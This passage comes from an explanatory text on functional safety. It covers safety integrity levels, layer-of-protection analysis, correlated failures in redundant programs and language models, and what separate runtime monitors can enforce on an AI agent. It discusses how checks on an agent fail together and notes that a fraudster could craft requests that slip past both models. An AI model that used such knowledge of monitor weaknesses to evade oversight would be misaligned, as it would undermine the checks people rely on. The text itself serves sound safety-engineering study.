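| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
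| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A target of 0.002 falls in SIL 2, but the owner still has to meet the 0.002 itself. A SIL 2 function can fail on almost 1 demand in 100, which would let the tank burst nearly five times as often as the owner can tolerate.

The middle column applies only to functions that rarely have to act. Electropedia limits low demand to at most one demand a year and at most twice the frequency of proof tests, which are periodic tests for hidden failures. With 0.5 demands a year, the owner must test the function at least once every four years.

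According to Lundteigen, engineers treat a target below 10⁻⁵ as unrealistic and go back to the design. Some industries exclude SIL 4, although many railway signalling functions meet it. She also stresses that a SIL belongs to a particular safety function, not to the equipment as a whole. The same controller might close one valve under a SIL 2 requirement and another under SIL 1.

### Sharing the target among several protections

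In another of Lundteigen's examples, an outlet valve closes unexpectedly once a year, and the owner can tolerate the resulting overpressure once in 1,000 years. An electronic shutdown function reduces the risk by a factor of 100 and a mechanical relief valve by a factor of 10, which together give the required 1,000. The shutdown function may fail on at most 1 demand in 100, which is the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, so she assigns the stricter level. The relief valve gets no SIL because the standard doesn't cover purely mechanical devices.

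An accident usually has several possible causes. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the analyst gives each cause a row in a table and multiplies its frequency by the failure probabilities of the protections that would stop it. The analyst then adds up the rows and compares the total with the tolerable frequency. In Lundteigen's table, the existing protections left an explosion frequency of once in 833 years, against a tolerable frequency of once in 10,000 years. Adding a function that fails on 1 demand in 20 reduced this to once in 16,667 years, so the new function needed only SIL 1, the lowest level.

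In LOPA, the analyst also may not assume that the plant's ordinary control system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10. Assuming a lower failure rate would mean treating it as a safety function, although it wasn't built to the requirements for one.

These multiplications assume that the protections fail independently. Leveson writes that nuclear engineers justified this by using barriers that worked on different physical principles, and that replacing physical devices with software invalidates the assumption.

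### Random failures and systematic faults

A random hardware failure happens when a part breaks or wears out at an unpredictable time. Across many similar parts, such failures occur at a fairly steady rate. Suppose the tank's inlet valve develops hidden failures at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the owner tests it once a year. A failure then stays hidden for half a year on average, so the probability that the valve is stuck when the pressure rises is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760/2, or 0.0022. That slightly exceeds the target of 0.002. Testing every six months halves the probability to 0.0011. As Lundteigen points out, more frequent tests shorten the time a failure stays hidden but don't make the valve more reliable.

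A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design, installation or maintenance. Suppose a programmer sets the inlet valve to close at 12 bar, but the tank can withstand only 10. The function will fail whenever it is needed, even if the hardware calculation gives 0.0011. Adding a second controller with the same program won't help, and neither will a test that only checks whether the valve closes on command.

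Software doesn't wear out, so all its own faults are systematic. When programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s, many engineers doubted they were suitable for safety functions, partly because a fault could stay hidden for years until particular conditions triggered it. Lundteigen acknowledges that the calculated failure probability leaves out some kinds of failure and can't always include systematic faults. IEC 61508 therefore adds requirements for how people work, intended to make the effect of systematic faults negligible compared with the SIL target.

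These requirements become stricter as the level rises. At every SIL, the standard highly recommends a programming language that supports automatic checks and avoids features that are hard to verify, such as unconditional jumps and recursion. At SIL 3 and 4, it also highly recommends systematically checking any parts of the language a program uses that are error-prone or difficult to analyse, but it makes no recommendation about such checks at SIL 1 and 2. A team that omits a highly recommended measure has to explain why. Project management is mandatory at every level, but its required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4.

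Using the term "SIL" for both a function's target and a component's development history can obscure the difference between them. IEC (2026) lists a clearer distinction between the two among the main changes in the standard's third edition. A function has a required SIL, while a component achieves a "systematic capability", which grades the protection against systematic faults.

### Whether a good process is evidence of a low failure rate

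Each SIL allows a tenth of the failures of the level below, but the tables of techniques don't link the extra measures to a tenfold improvement. A team that moves from SIL 2 to SIL 3 might add checks on error-prone code and manage its project more strictly. Its program will probably have fewer faults, but how often those faults cause failures depends on the inputs that trigger them, so one fault triggered by a common input can cause more failures than fifty triggered by inputs that never occur.

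The result is also hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that a continuously running function meets the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, testers need about 30 million hours without such a failure. One copy would take more than 3,400 years to accumulate those hours, while a thousand copies in the field would take 3.4 years. Lundteigen reports that Exida, a certification company, suggests the same 30 million hours, across at least ten applications, as sufficient operating experience for a device, but she warns that a software upgrade can invalidate the earlier data. SIL 4 requires ten times as many hours, which is close to the range that Butler and Finelli considered impossible to demonstrate by experiment.

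A careful team can also faithfully implement a bad requirement, as the Mars lander's programmers did. Leveson repeats a story in which an American aviation chief said "Of course it is safe, we certified it" when a film-maker asked him about the DC-10's baggage door, which had already failed in two accidents.

Defenders of process requirements reasonably answer that the level was never a measurement of the software. Lundteigen explains that a failure probability is useful in reliability analysis but gives engineers little guidance on how to write a program or which tools to use, whereas a SIL specifies how much effort is necessary. DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, rules out using its software levels as failure rates in a safety assessment. Many of the required activities also produce direct evidence about the program. A reviewer who compares the code with the tank's design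 data can find the 12-bar mistake, which a record of working hours would not reveal.

Commercial aviation's good safety record can't show how much the software process contributed to it. Leveson attributes the record partly to tight regulation and to designs that change slowly enough for engineers to learn from past accidents. She also writes that accident rates rose on aircraft that introduced computerised controls and displays.

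On balance, the defence justifies requiring a good process for dangerous software, but it doesn't justify using a program's SIL 3 certificate as grounds for entering 10⁻⁷ in a fault tree.

### Splitting a requirement between two parts of a car

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, defines automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, the strictest. Functions that need no special safety measures are labelled QM, for quality management. Engineers choose a level for each safety goal by judging how severe the injuries could be, how often a car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how well the driver could keep the car under control. The goal of preventing a steering motor from turning the wheels by itself on a motorway would typically get ASIL D.

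Developing a complex controller to ASIL D is expensive. ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers replace one requirement with two redundant ones, each sufficient to achieve the safety goal, and assign them to separate elements at lower levels. An ASIL D requirement can become two B(D) requirements, one C(D) and one A(D), or one D(D) and one QM(D). The letter in brackets records the original level because engineers must still do some of the work, such as integrating the two elements, to ASIL D.

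For the steering motor, one controller could calculate how far to turn the wheels, while another, with its own sensor and power supply, cuts the current if the motor moves against the driver's input. Both could be ASIL B(D) if sufficiently independent. Engineers have to look for anything that could make both controllers fail, such as a shared power supply or the same misunderstood requirement, and for ways one could interfere with the other. If they find a plausible common cause, they must remove it or develop the controllers to ASIL D. Two copies of the same program aren't independent enough, because every design fault in one is also in the other.

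Decomposing an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements reduces the work required against systematic faults, on the reasoning that two different mistakes would have to cause trouble at the same time. Engineers don't justify the split by multiplying two "ASIL B probabilities", and the target for random hardware failures stays the same. The complete arrangement still has to meet the target for an ASIL D goal, which is below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

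IEC 61508 allows a larger increase for hardware. In one of Lundteigen's examples, three parallel channels qualify individually for SIL 1, SIL 1 and SIL 2. Any one of them can perform the function, so the arrangement tolerates two failures. The standard therefore adds two to the highest individual level, which allows the combination to be used up to SIL 4, though engineers must separately calculate its failure probability. For systematic capability, the standard allows a combination of independent elements to gain only one level.

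Aviation has development assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure would not affect safety. The levels determine how much work developers must do. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D. As in cars, two sufficiently independent elements can sometimes each have level B where a single element would need level A.

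The numerical target for aircraft is a clear example of dividing a risk. European certification guidance starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributes about a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. It then assumes, for convenience and not from a count, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which leaves a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

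### Applying integrity levels to an agent

Suppose the travel agent proposes ten cancellations a day that would each leave a traveller without a bed, and a separate check has to block them. Tests show that the check misses 1 in 500, the same fraction as the tank's protective function, so a manager calls it SIL 2. But the tank needs protection once every two years, while the check gets 3,650 demands a year. The check therefore lets through about seven dangerous cancellations a year, whereas the tank bursts once in a thousand years.

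With so many demands, the correct measure is dangerous failures per hour. Seven dangerous failures a year is about 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 80 times the upper limit for SIL 1. To get below the upper limit for SIL 2, the check would have to miss no more than 1 dangerous cancellation in about 417,000. This comparison is loose, because the hourly measure suits equipment that stays broken until someone repairs it, whereas a check can misjudge one request and get the next one right.

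Without a check, the agent's own commands take effect immediately. This is closer to continuous operation, in which a dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless something else intervenes. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reprints IEC's explanation, gives furnace burners and aircraft's electronic flight controls as examples.

The distinction between random and systematic failures is also less useful in practice for a trained model. The model doesn't wear out, and every copy has the same weaknesses, so its faults are systematic. Yet its failures look random because customers' requests vary and many models choose their words partly by chance. The Princeton researchers' airline agent approved the same refund in three of five attempts. Replacing the computer would not fix this, as it might fix an intermittent hardware fault, and a second copy of the model would have the same tendency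 to approve the refund.

The travel company can still measure how often the model fails on a given mix of requests, but it can't treat that rate as a fixed property of a component, like a valve's failure rate.

The usual response to systematic faults is a strict development process, but the established one is difficult to apply to a trained model. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI. She picks out four properties from the standard that are hard to achieve:

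- Developers can't easily show that the specification is correct, because much of it is implicit in the training data.
- They can't review a trained model for design faults as they would review ordinary code.
- The model isn't simple enough for people to understand and fully verify.
- Its behaviour may be unpredictable if the training data were incomplete or its performance declines.

For a low-demand function, the upper limit of SIL 2 is a failure probability of 1 in 100, which the company could demonstrate with only 299 failure-free trials if they represented the situations in which the function will be needed. IEC 61508 would still require the development work. The company also can't substitute a certificate for the missing tests, because no accepted process for trained models has grades that correspond to failure rates.

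### Standards for AI in safety functions

Standards bodies have started to fill this gap, but most of the binding requirements are unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help people design safety functions. As a technical report, it offers guidance rather than mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko, so complying with it can't by itself support a SIL claim.

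TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and engineers can identify suitable ones. For class III, nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. TR 5469 combines these classes with usage levels, which depend on how much the AI can influence the safety function.

Germany's commission for occupational safety standards (KAN) objected in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, its comment on the 2022 draft, that this scheme ignored the actual risk from the whole system. The objection is serious because the same image-recognition model could stop a toy or an industrial press. An engineer would still need a separate risk analysis to decide how much confidence the function requires.

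A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to turn the guidance into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, DIN's German project page for Part 1, it covers AI within a safety function and is meant to be used alongside existing safety standards. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a new project in May 2024. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period on 11 April 2026.

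The third edition of IEC 61508 is supposed to refer to this specification. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software in combination with TS 22440. It gives no way to apply the standard to class III software, although the hardware that runs such software can have a SIL. The final wording may differ. IEC's vote on Part 1 is due to close on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association, which contributes to the revision, expects the new edition in early 2027. The 2010 edition remains in force until then.

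Carmakers have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in 2024. The scope in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* lists "output insufficiencies" of AI elements separately from systematic errors and random hardware errors. This is useful because a model can give an inadequate answer even when no part has broken and nobody can point to a faulty line of code. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* describes a framework that runs from safety requirements and data quality to the evidence for an assurance argument about the whole system. A learned component in a car can therefore contribute to a safety claim, but the manufacturer has to argue the case for that particular system and still has no grade that it could convert into a failure rate.

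The travel company can't take an integrity claim for its language model directly from any of these documents. PAS 8800 is for road vehicles. A general-purpose agent that acts on open-ended requests would probably belong in class III for now, because nobody can specify its behaviour fully enough to choose sufficient methods. A narrow classifier that detects a person near a machine is more likely to reach class II.

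The company could meanwhile borrow LOPA's cautious rule for ordinary control systems. The analyst would assume that the model's judgement prevents at most nine in ten dangerous cancellations, however well the model performs in tests. The other protections would have to provide the rest of the risk reduction.

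## Independence and failures that occur together

If the travel company adds a second check on its agent's refunds, and each check misses 1% of wrong refunds, the two together will miss 0.01% only if they fail independently. Engineers assume this independence when they multiply failure probabilities in a LOPA table. Butler and Finelli thought nobody could demonstrate it for very reliable programs. Researchers have measured how often failures coincide in less reliable programs and, recently, in language models.

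### Common causes and the beta factor

Redundant hardware components often fail together because something affects all of them. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Two checks on a refund can also fail together, for example if a booking tool gives both the same wrong date.

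The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for this. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. If each component fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Each of the two checks misses 1% of wrong refunds. If a tenth of those misses share a cause, both checks miss 0.1% of wrong refunds through shared causes and another 0.0081% through separate ones. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times what it would be if the checks failed independently.

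Nearly all of that comes from the first term, which further checks do not reduce. A third check of the same kind would lower the total only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Halving β would lower it to 0.059%, so the company would gain more from finding and removing a shared cause.

Engineers estimate β for valves and sensors from failure records, or from checklists about how far the components share a design, a location and a maintenance crew. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables all the components. With programs, a difficult input may cause some versions to fail but not others.

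### Difficult inputs

Butler and Finelli examined N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed why the versions can fail together even if the teams that write them never communicate.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. If a thousand teams wrote the program, θ(x) would be roughly the fraction of their versions that got x wrong. The probability that one version fails on a random input is the average of θ over all inputs, E θ.

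Now take two versions. On a particular input x, they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is E(θ²). The variance of θ is E(θ²) − (E θ)², so

P(both fail) = (E θ)² + Var θ

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. When one version fails, the input is probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail too. Mixing easy and hard tasks had a similar effect in Zhao's analysis of agents, making the failure rate seem to drop as a task went on.

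Suppose two versions each fail half the time, independently of each other, on the same 2% of requests and never fail on the other 98%. Each version then fails on 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, of all requests. Both fail together on 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5%, which is fifty times the 0.01% we would expect if their failures were independent across all requests.

A vote among three versions goes wrong when at least two of them fail, which on a given input has probability 3θ² − 2θ³. When θ is 0.5, this is also 0.5, so the voting system fails on 1% of requests and three programs do no better than one. Voting helps on inputs that defeat fewer than half of the versions and makes things worse on inputs that defeat more than half. The effect of redundancy can therefore vary greatly even if single versions always fail 1% of the time:

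| Share of inputs that cause trouble | Chance that a version fails on them | One version fails | Both of two fail | Vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25% | 80% | 1% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Even in the third row, a second version has some use if the company doesn't have to act on every answer. The company could run both versions and send each disagreement to an employee. Exactly one version would fail on 1% of requests, and the employee would see those. Both would fail on 0.5%, so undetected failures would fall by at least half, and by more if the two versions sometimes gave different wrong answers.

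### Forced diversity

Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes versions that all come from the same kind of development. Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989 to teams that deliberately work in different ways, a strategy known as forced diversity. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, explains the idea: what is difficult for one team may be easy for another that uses a different process. If the two processes have difficulties θ₁ and θ₂, then

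P(both fail) = E θ₁ × E θ₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose the first process produces versions that fail half the time on 2% of requests, and the second produces versions that fail half the time on a different 2%. A version from the first process and a version from the second never fail together, which is better than independence. But if just 1 in 50 of the requests that are hard for one process are also hard for the other, the two versions fail together as often as they would if their failures were independent.

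Bishop describes a case in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a nuclear reactor protection system. Researchers later switched individual faults on and off to see which pairs caused failures together. Some pairs never did, because one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0. Other pairs caused failures together far more often than they would have if the faults were independent, mostly because of problems in the requirements.

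Asking teams to use different programming languages seems to do little to reduce shared faults. Bishop found hardly any relationship between the two. The specification matters more, and ordinary testing may not remove the mistakes it causes. In one German experiment, 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification, but so did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

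Leveson and John Knight ran the best-known test of the independence assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any reference book but not each other.

Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a carefully tested reference program. Each program produced 241 results per input, and a single wrong result counted as a failure.

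Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 127 inputs with multiple failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

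Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Differences in background gave little protection, since the version written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

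Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they tested. They wrote that N-version programming might still work, but that engineers should not calculate its reliability by assuming independence.

### The dispute over the experiment

Advocates of N-version programming, including Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method and later co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy, objected. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual student exercise, with too little testing and no proper rules for communication between the teams and the project's coordinators. They also argued that their own experiment at UCLA, with six programs in six languages, had given different results.

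Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, much less than the rates reported in earlier UCLA experiments. The six-language study had counted identical faults, but different faults can also cause failures on the same input. As far as Knight and Leveson could tell from the study's published papers, nobody had tested whether its programs failed independently. They also pointed out that a NASA team including John Kelly, one of the critics, had collected comparable data from 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

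Another objection concerned the definition of failure. A former student of Avizienis argued that if two of three programs give different wrong answers, the voter can detect that there is no majority, so the system has not produced a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when one is needed has failed. The right definition depends on the application. An aircraft's flight controls have to keep working, but the travel company can ask a traveller to wait while an employee decides.

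Bishop's review gives some support to the critics' point about development methods. In the NASA experiment, a group of three programs failed on average about a quarter as often as a single program. In a later flight-control experiment, whose teams tested more thoroughly and corrected ambiguities in the specification as they worked, the improvement was about thirteenfold. Better methods therefore increased the benefit of redundancy, but failures were still not independent, and common faults limited the gain in some groups.

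Bishop also gives a reason not to generalise from the size of the effect in Knight and Leveson's results. Programs can fail together even if their internal errors are independent, because the same inputs expose both errors. Suppose two refund programs each miscalculate the cancellation fee on a random 10% of requests, but the fee affects the refund on only 1 request in 20. On the other 19, a wrong fee does not change the refund, which Bishop calls error masking. Each program then pays a wrong refund on 0.5% of requests, and both do so on 0.05%, which is twenty times the rate expected if they failed independently. The interceptor program has many places where a correct condition can hide an incorrect one, so Bishop suggests it may be close to a worst case.

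### The experiment repeated with coding agents

It is now easy to have a program written many times. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding agents running 23 models between them, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Ron and colleagues then ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

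On 429 inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with the 115.36 inputs expected if failures were independent. Using different languages and agents did not prevent these shared failures. Twenty-one versions failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these versions, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Ron and colleagues also found an ambiguity about angles that affected fewer versions.

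Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and took a majority vote within each. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a group, and 11,844 groups (68%) never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The gain looks smaller when we compare the groups with single versions. Of the 48 versions, 27 (56%) never failed, so the typical version, like the typical group, had no failures. These 27 versions also explain most of the groups that never failed. A group with at least two of them always has a correct majority, and 10,296 of the 11,844 flawless groups had at least two.

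The mean for single versions is high largely because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Voting removed most of that program's effect, but a longer acceptance test would have done so too. A program with that failure rate has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests and almost no chance of passing 1,000.

Voting did much less to reduce failures from shared mistakes. The published figures fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. Any group that includes at least two of those versions then fails on all 419. There are 5,406 such groups, and their failures alone would give a mean of 130.96 across all groups. On those inputs, θ is 18/48, or 0.375, and voting lowers the failure probability only to about 0.31. On this reading, voting reduced average failures from 157 to 131 on the 419 difficult inputs, and from about 230 to almost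 none on all other inputs.

The students' programs gained more from voting than the coding agents' programs did. In their reply to the critics, Knight and Leveson give average failure rates of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three, about an eighteenfold improvement, compared with threefold for the agents' programs. Yet the students' programs had ten times as many coincident failures as independence predicts, and the agents' programs had only 3.7 times as many. The two comparisons can disagree because an input counts as one coincident failure whether two or eighteen versions fail on it, while the benefit of voting depends on how many versions share a mistake. By Bishop's count, no fault in the 1986 experiment occurred in more than 4 of the 27 programs.

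Ron and colleagues used one specification, a different reference program and a single attempt for each combination of agent, model and language, so it is too early to conclude that coding agents are less diverse than students. Another run might produce fewer versions with the circle mistake.

### Generated code on more varied problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) uses 224 programming-contest problems, so its results depend less on any one mistake. The researchers asked twelve models to solve each problem in five languages, with three kinds of instructions, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests.

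Among the remaining programs, about two-thirds of pairs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than expected by chance. The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Some of this overlap is the Eckhardt and Lee effect, because the chance calculation treats all tests in a category as equally difficult.

Majority voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Nogueira and colleagues calculated that groups of three achieved 43% of the gain they would have had if the programs had failed independently, and groups of five achieved 44%. Groups of three programs from the same model achieved only 27%. Mixing languages helped slightly, and changing the instructions made almost no difference. A company should therefore expect less benefit from voting if it asks one model the same question in three different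 ways than if it asks three models.

Even so, no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. The most reliable pair scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS, one of the two models in that pair, scored 0.98 by itself.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs, from 15 problems. On one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had the same underlying mistake, although the 34 failed in 16 different patterns and so looked diverse. These programs used overall features of a grid, such as its size, and ignored how the values were arranged. A different set of tests might have made them fail together more often.

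The study did not include the largest frontier models, and it used contest problems, which have clearer specifications than most commercial software. This could make shared misunderstandings rarer in the study than at the travel company, whose refund rules have gaps.

### When every model is wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, asked how often all the models in a large collection get the same question wrong. A system that can only return an answer one of its models gave must fail on those questions, however well it votes or chooses among the answers.

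All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best single model was right on 83.6% of the problems, and a perfect way of choosing between the models could have raised this to 94.8%. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen trained a program to choose which model should answer each question, but it achieved only 9% of the possible improvement. Three more powerful selection methods achieved none of it.

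Chen's β is the rate at which all the models are wrong at once, not the beta factor. But his proposed explanation resembles the beta-factor model. He suggests that there are some questions every model gets wrong, so adding models cannot reduce the failure rate below the share of such questions. Mistakes in the answer key would look the same, since every model that solved the problem correctly would be marked wrong.

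Measuring how often pairs of models fail together doesn't reveal this rate. Suppose requests come in four equally common kinds, and models A, B and C get them wrong in one of two ways:

| Kind of request | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, exactly as independence predicts. But in the first case, the three models are never all wrong, and the majority is wrong on three-quarters of requests. In the second, all three are wrong a quarter of the time, and the majority is wrong on a quarter of requests. Testing only pairs would not distinguish the two cases. On the real mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise data predicted that all 67 models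 would be wrong together 2.1% of the time, less than half the observed rate.

The form of the question also affects how often every model fails. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right, but with dozens of models and only a few options, at least one will often be right by luck. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 questions of this kind, every model was wrong on 10 of them. The travel agent's requests do not come with answer options, so the open-ended result is more relevant to it.

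### Choosing models that differ

If shared mistakes limit redundancy, the travel company needs a way to find models that make different mistakes. Choosing models from different suppliers is not enough. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which models from different companies chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

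Tieman and Markou tried to predict such agreement from ordinary writing. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs, as in a zip file. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They corrected for similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often, then compared the models' errors on ten other sets of questions.

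Models whose writing differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers, after allowing for how capable the models were and how similar their answers were in meaning. The rank correlation was weak but consistent, averaging −0.216 and negative on all ten sets. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

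The company could use such a measure to draw up a shortlist when it can't inspect the models themselves. It would still have to test the combinations, because Tieman and Markou studied pairs of models and did not check whether groups chosen this way perform better.

### What a second model can support

Suppose the travel agent proposes 10 wrong refunds a day, and a second model reviews every proposal. The second model misses 1% of made-up errors, so a manager expects one wrong refund to get through every ten days. But it misses 40% of the agent's real errors, because the same requests are difficult for both models. Four wrong refunds a day then reach customers, forty times the manager's estimate. Without the second model, all ten would have reached them, so it may well be worth paying for.

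Redundancy can be useful even when failures are not independent. The company can claim the reduction it has measured on the agent's real errors, but it can't multiply two separate test results and claim the product. Even with a second model, the company still needs 30,000 clean runs to support its claim of fewer than 1 wrong refund in 10,000 requests.

An organization that combines several models should also compare the arrangement with the best single model it could buy. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models and found that a simple vote did worse on average than the best member of the group, by 10 percentage points on hard questions and 2 on easier ones. Two weak models can outvote a strong one, but when the models were of similar quality, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points on one set of questions. On another set,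 the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right. Engineers have proposed testing programs by running two versions on many inputs and investigating only the disagreements, so that they don't have to work out every correct answer. Knight and Leveson warned that this depends on the versions rarely making the same mistake. If each of the company's models is missing the rule that sale tickets are non-refundable, both will approve the refund, and the test will record a success. Disagreements are more informative, because when two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one must be wrong.

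The company can therefore send an employee the requests on which the models disagree, and check a random sample of agreements to estimate how many shared mistakes get through. That estimate would not hold for a fraudster, who would look for a request that gets past both models.

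## What a separate safety monitor can enforce

A second model catches some of the travel agent's wrong refunds, but the company has to measure how many. For some rules, a much simpler check works better. A short program can keep a running total of refunds on each booking and block any payment that would take the total above what the customer paid. If the program is correct and every payment goes through it, it blocks all such payments, whatever model the agent uses. The company can then accept a new model every three weeks without testing this rule again.

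A separate monitor can't enforce every rule. Theorists have worked out fairly exactly which rules it can enforce by watching a system and stopping it. Aircraft engineers have taken a practical approach to the problem because they want to use controllers they can't fully verify.

### Safety and liveness

A run is the sequence of states that a system passes through. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every run as infinite, so it represents a program that stops as repeating its last state forever. It defines a property as a set of runs, and a system has the property if all its possible runs are in the set.

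A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. More precisely, any run that violates the property does so by some finite point, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. "Never refund more than the customer paid" is a safety property because an excess refund violates it immediately, even if the refund is later corrected.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. More exactly, every partial run can still continue in a way that satisfies the property. "Eventually answer every valid request" is a liveness property. An agent that has left a request unanswered for a year hasn't yet violated this property, because it could still answer tomorrow.

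This sense of "safety" differs from the everyday one. If a traveller's hotel closes after a fire, the requirement that the agent eventually find her another room is a liveness property, even though its purpose is to keep her from harm.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Pay every valid refund exactly once" consists of a safety property (never pay a refund twice, or without a valid request) and a liveness property (eventually pay every valid refund). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a system's runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

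To prove this for any property P, let S contain every run that never reaches a point where P has become impossible. S is a safety property, because a run outside S has reached such a point and nothing later can undo that. S contains every run in P, but it may also contain extra runs, such as one in which the agent never pays wrongly but postpones a valid refund forever. Let L contain every run except these extra ones. The runs in both S and L are then exactly the runs in P.

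We still have to show that L is a liveness property, which means that any beginning of a run can be continued into a run in L. If P is still possible, we can continue the run so that P holds, which puts it in L. If P has become impossible, every continuation lies outside S, so it isn't one of the extra runs and must be in L.

Safety and liveness properties are defined differently, and only the trivial property that allows every run is both. They also need different proofs. Engineers usually prove a safety property by showing that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. They prove a liveness property by showing that the remaining work keeps shrinking until none is left.

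But the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful division. Alpern and Schneider also proved that if a system has at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. We could divide the refund limit this way too, but no finite record of a run could show a violation of either half.

### What a monitor can do by halting

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that watch each step of a program and halt it when the next step would break a rule. He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

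The monitor observes one run at a time, so the rule must allow a verdict on each run alone. It can't observe future steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so it can't allow a violation on the grounds that a later step might correct it. Any rejection must also come after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

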